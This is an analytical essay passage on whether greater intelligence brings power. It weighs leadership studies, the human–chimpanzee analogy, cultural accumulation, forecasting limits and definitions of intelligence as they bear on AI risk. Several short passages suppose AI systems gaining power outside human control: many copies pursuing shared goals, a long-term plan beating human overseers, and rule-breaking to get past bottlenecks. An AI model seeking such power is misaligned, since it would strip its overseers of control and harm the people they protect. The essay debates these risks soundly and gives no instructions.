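If Patel is right about authority and trust, leader emergence covers a large part of power. *Intelligence as Privilege Escalation*, an online essay, suggests why this kind of power might not go to the most intelligent people. Voters need to be able to tell whether a leader will serve their interests. This is easier with someone who follows plain principles than with someone who calculates every move, so a candidate could lose an election because they are a brilliant strategist.

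People can also gain power without anyone's approval. A thief who breaks into a bank's computers controls its money without any followers. The philosopher Nick Bostrom lists "cognitive superpowers" that an AI might develop, including hacking, technology research and economic productivity. Barak and Edelman reply that these are skills for engineers and scientists, whom leaders employ.

That is a fair description of human organisations, where engineers rarely seize control. But each engineer needs a salary and can't do much alone, and the company can replace any one of them. A reply to Patel on the Effective Altruism Forum imagines thousands of nearly identical copies of one AI working towards the same goals. Studies of human leaders can't tell us whether such a workforce would stay as dependent as human engineers are, because that would depend on who could switch it off.

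Patel's example of Richard Trevithick also shows that power is different from leadership. Trevithick invented the high-pressure steam engine and died in poverty, but Britain had many inventors like him, and their work helped it build an empire. A study of leadership would have counted him as an intelligent man who led nobody, even though his intelligence added to Britain's power more than his own.

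Patel also cites the economist Garett Jones, who finds that IQ correlates only modestly with a person's income but strongly with national outcomes. Patel attributes this difference to intelligent people benefiting those around them. But it could arise without such benefits, because individual luck mostly cancels out across millions of people, so a weak relationship among individuals can become a strong one among national averages. Wealthier countries also have better schools and health care, which can raise test scores. The national correlation is therefore weak evidence that intelligence makes countries powerful, though it does show that one can infer little about groups from a correlation among individuals.

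### What a correlation among people leaves out

A trait can correlate with leadership only if people differ in it. Everyone in a typical discussion group can speak the language, so this ability won't correlate with leading the group, although it would be hard to lead without it. The correlation may miss some of the benefit of intelligence for the same reason. One of Patel's readers asks whether someone with an IQ of 70 could become president. If the correlation is .25 and the relationship is linear, that person has about a fifth of an average person's chance of reaching the top 1% of leaders. If the real chance is much lower, a certain amount of intelligence is close to a requirement, and the correlation understates its importance because most people meet it.

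The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2008), in *My Childhood Role Model*, applies similar reasoning to humanity as a whole. In everyday life, intelligence seems to range from the "village idiot" to Einstein. Yudkowsky places both near the low end of a much longer scale, just past the mouse and the chimpanzee, because they have the same brain structures with at most minor genetic differences. On this view, the leadership studies compare people of nearly equal intelligence, so a low correlation between intelligence and leadership would be unsurprising, just as hours would correlate weakly with pay in a café where everyone works about 40 hours a week.

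Yudkowsky recalls that the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter saw the drawing at a conference in 2006 and objected that Einstein should be "way off on the right". The two may have had different scales in mind. Yudkowsky measures differences in brain design, which are small between any two people. If the scale were the number of physics problems a mind can solve, Einstein would be far ahead, and many people would score zero along with the chimpanzee. A small difference in design can make a large difference in performance, just as one faulty part can stop a car.

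IQ scores only rank people against one another, so they can't show which scale is right. A narrow human range is a plausible reason to distrust the correlation, but no one has measured how narrow that range is.

If the differences in intelligence between people are too small to reveal what intelligence does, then the careers of exceptionally clever people aren't evidence that it brings power either. Anyone who uses this narrow range to defend the claim that intelligence brings power has to look for evidence outside the human species.

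### Humans, chimpanzees and leopards

Humans are more intelligent than chimpanzees and decide whether chimpanzees survive. Many people who worry about AI expect a superintelligent machine to have the same kind of advantage over humans. *Humans, chimpanzees and other animals* objects that the human case is a sample of one. Chimpanzees are presumably more intelligent than the lions and leopards that live near them, but they don't dominate those animals, which quite often kill them. The essay finds that the smartest animal in an area doesn't generally control it. It suggests that humans crossed some threshold that other animals haven't reached, and that it is an open question whether a similar threshold separates humans from future machines.

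Accumulated culture is the most popular candidate for the threshold. People learn from one another and add to that knowledge, while a chimpanzee's discoveries mostly die with it. Barak and Edelman think this difference may matter more than the gap in individual intelligence. They point out that Newton had an advantage over Archimedes because he lived later and had more of other people's work to build on, not because he was smarter.

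The anthropologist Joseph Henrich has written a book arguing for the cultural explanation. According to a summary in the discussion under the essay, chimpanzees beat people on some tests of working memory and reaction speed, and European explorers died in places where local people lived comfortably, because the explorers lacked local knowledge. Some small, isolated societies lost the ability to make complex technology such as boats.

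The timing of human gains in power also seems to count against the idea that a better brain brings power immediately. Vinding (2020), in *Chimps, Humans, and AI*, notes that the great leap in human abilities came long after the ancestors of humans and chimpanzees separated. Chapman goes further and says that "for hundreds of thousands of years humans were not more powerful than chimpanzees", until technology began to accumulate a few thousand years ago.

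The late growth of technology doesn't show that brains were unimportant. According to a passage reproduced in DeLong's *What Is Man That Thou Art Mindful*, cumulative culture began at least hundreds of thousands of years ago, and probably millions. Knowledge that grows by a steady percentage looks almost flat for most of its history, so cumulative culture could have started early even though technology grew rapidly only much later. In Henrich's account, brains and culture also developed together. Cooking, for example, made it possible to live with a smaller stomach and a larger brain, which could in turn learn more. Chimpanzees that live among people don't pick up engineering, so the ability to absorb a culture must itself depend partly on intelligence, broadly defined.

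The cultural explanation does make the low correlation between individuals' intelligence and leadership easier to understand. Members of the same society can draw on largely the same language, technology and institutions. If these are the main source of human power, differences in intelligence between individuals needn't have much effect on how much power each has. Studies of leaderless discussions can't measure the value of culture, because every participant has it.

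The argument is less successful as reassurance about AI. Several people in the discussion point out that AI models learn from far more text than anyone could read, and that one AI could pass everything it knows to a copy in moments. If power comes from gathering and sharing knowledge, machines may become very good at it. The essay's author replies that starting to accumulate knowledge may have been a much bigger step than doing it faster would be. Narayanan and Kapoor raise a more basic objection to the comparison in *AI as Normal Technology*, their 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, where they object to treating AI as something "akin to a separate species".

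### Whether extra intelligence keeps helping

The human data can't show what happens beyond the human range, so sceptics need another reason to think that more intelligence would stop bringing more power. Barak and Edelman argue that the world is too chaotic for anyone to plan far ahead, so better reasoning helps less the further ahead one plans.

They use weather forecasting as their model. A sophisticated forecast easily beats a simple one for tomorrow, but for a day several months away, neither does much better than the seasonal average. Suppose, as a simplification, that errors in a forecast double every two days. Making the initial measurements a thousand times more accurate then delays the same error by about ten doublings, or 20 days, and another thousandfold improvement adds only another 20 days. A forecaster whose measurements were a million times more accurate than its rivals' would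 therefore gain only about 40 days, and would still know almost nothing about the weather next year.

However, an agent can gain power without seeing far ahead. A cyclist can't predict every bump in the road but stays upright by reacting quickly. Small advantages also add up. If one of two rival firms makes the better decision 52% of the time, it has about an 89% chance of being ahead after 1,000 independent decisions, even without a long-term plan.

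Barak and Edelman answer that people will have AI systems too, so the contest would be between an AI with long-term goals and people who use AI for short-term tasks. Both sides would have similar short-term advantages. Their conclusion depends on people keeping control of those systems and being able to check and approve the systems' work fast enough to keep up. One of their readers adds that an AI would need only one long-term plan to succeed, so their argument holds only if every such plan would fail.

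They also use the Swedish scores to support the idea of diminishing returns, since politicians and executives, whose decisions they consider long-term, scored lower than doctors. Another reader disputes this division of jobs, pointing out that mathematicians and engineers also follow plans that take years to produce results. A simpler explanation for the scores is that medical schools select students largely by academic results, whereas mayors don't have to pass an exam.

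Kapoor and colleagues describe a different limit. Even if AI greatly speeds up drug discovery, clinical trials take years because of regulation and safety risks. Greater intelligence can't shorten a wait that the law requires, though Kapoor and colleagues treat this as a reason to ask whether testing could be made faster. Such bottlenecks limit how quickly a law-abiding organisation can turn intelligence into results, but they are less of an obstacle to someone willing to break the rules, and they don't determine who gains power in the meantime.

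### Two meanings of intelligence

Much of this dispute comes from using "intelligence" in two senses. In the leadership studies, it means a score on a standardised test. In debates about AI, it often means something closer to the definition in Legg and Hutter's *Universal Intelligence* (2007), which says that intelligence "measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". Legg and Hutter distilled this from psychologists' definitions and deliberately left out any list of mental skills. On their account, any capacity that helps an agent succeed is a possible cause of intelligence, including memory, reasoning, planning and capacities that people don't have.

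They also turned the definition into a formula:

universal intelligence = sum over all environments μ of 2^(−K(μ)) × V(μ)

An environment here is any situation a computer program could describe, with rewards that represent the goal. V(μ) is the total reward the agent can expect to earn in environment μ, and K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. Each extra bit halves an environment's weight, so simple environments count most. The formula has no term for vocabulary, arithmetic or anything else on an IQ test.

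A definition of this kind measures how well an agent does from many different starting points, which isn't the same as holding power. Patel objects that it makes Stalin the most intelligent person who ever lived. This is a little hasty, because Stalin's rule of the Soviet Union would be only one environment in an infinite sum, and in most of the others he would not have a secret police to rely on.

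If intelligence means the ability to achieve goals in almost any situation, it comes close to the ability to gain power. Power helps with most goals, so an agent that is better at achieving its goals will usually be better at getting power when it needs it. This makes the claim that greater intelligence brings greater power nearly true by definition, and no survey of managers could refute it. The leadership studies don't test the claim because they didn't measure intelligence in this sense, and they couldn't have done so directly. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011) describes the formula for universal intelligence as a theoretical definition that is unsuitable for evaluating real agents.

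We also learn little about any actual machine from a claim that is nearly true by definition. An agent could have a high average across all environments and still achieve little in one that offers it no opportunities. More importantly, it doesn't follow from the definition that an AI that excels at mathematics is also good at achieving goals in general. Someone who argues that AI will soon far surpass people on difficult tests, and will therefore get whatever it wants, has switched from one meaning of "intelligence" to another. Sceptics make the reverse switch when they use IQ scores to refute a claim about the ability to achieve goals.

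The 2025 version of Yudkowsky's argument uses the broader meaning from the start. *Isn't intelligence overrated?*, a page on the website for his book with Nate Soares, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, answers the objection that success takes charisma as well as brains by pointing out that charisma isn't "a substance produced by your kidneys". The page defines artificial intelligence as an artificial version of everything that separates human brains from those of mice, including whatever lets an orator move a crowd to tears. Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues (2025), in *The Problem*, similarly define superintelligence as AI that substantially surpasses humans "in all capacities".

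If intelligence includes charisma, .25 is no longer the relevant correlation. Tested intelligence and the Big Five together would correlate with leader emergence at up to about .59. The limit for everything stable about a person is higher still, but that includes height and family name as well as the brain. Under this broad definition of intelligence, the human evidence fits the idea that what is in people's heads has a lot to do with who leads.

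The broad meaning of intelligence also has a problem, because much of what happens in a brain isn't an ability. Extraversion is a way of behaving, and a machine with a hundred times as much of it might not be more capable. It is also unclear whether developers will build AI with the full set of human abilities and traits. Patel accepts that a digital mind could have Donald Trump's skills and drives, but doubts that training AI on tasks such as coding makes it much better at gaining power.

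However, social skill need not be separate from AI's other capabilities. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) found that AI shifted people's political attitudes 4.6 percentage points further than elite debaters did. The AI's advantage over coached debaters vanished when the researchers limited it to human speed and message length, and most of the AI's effect faded within months.

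### The opposite mistake

The correlation between intelligence and leadership is positive almost everywhere in these studies, but that doesn't prove that intelligence brings power. Upbringing and schooling may account for some of the correlation, as may rules such as the Swedish army's minimum test score for officers.

Leadership is also relative. If everyone's IQ rose by 15 points, a country would still have one prime minister and a committee would still have one chair. A correlation between intelligence and leadership can show that intelligence helps people get ahead of others, but not whether a more intelligent population would have more power over disease or the weather, which is closer to what people mean when they say that intelligence made humans powerful.

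Finally, people compare candidates with a prototype of a leader, and that prototype is human. A machine might do much better than any person on the same tests and still gain no followers, if people never thought of it as a candidate. Or they might trust it more than they would trust a person with the same scores. We can't tell which would happen from a correlation among human candidates.
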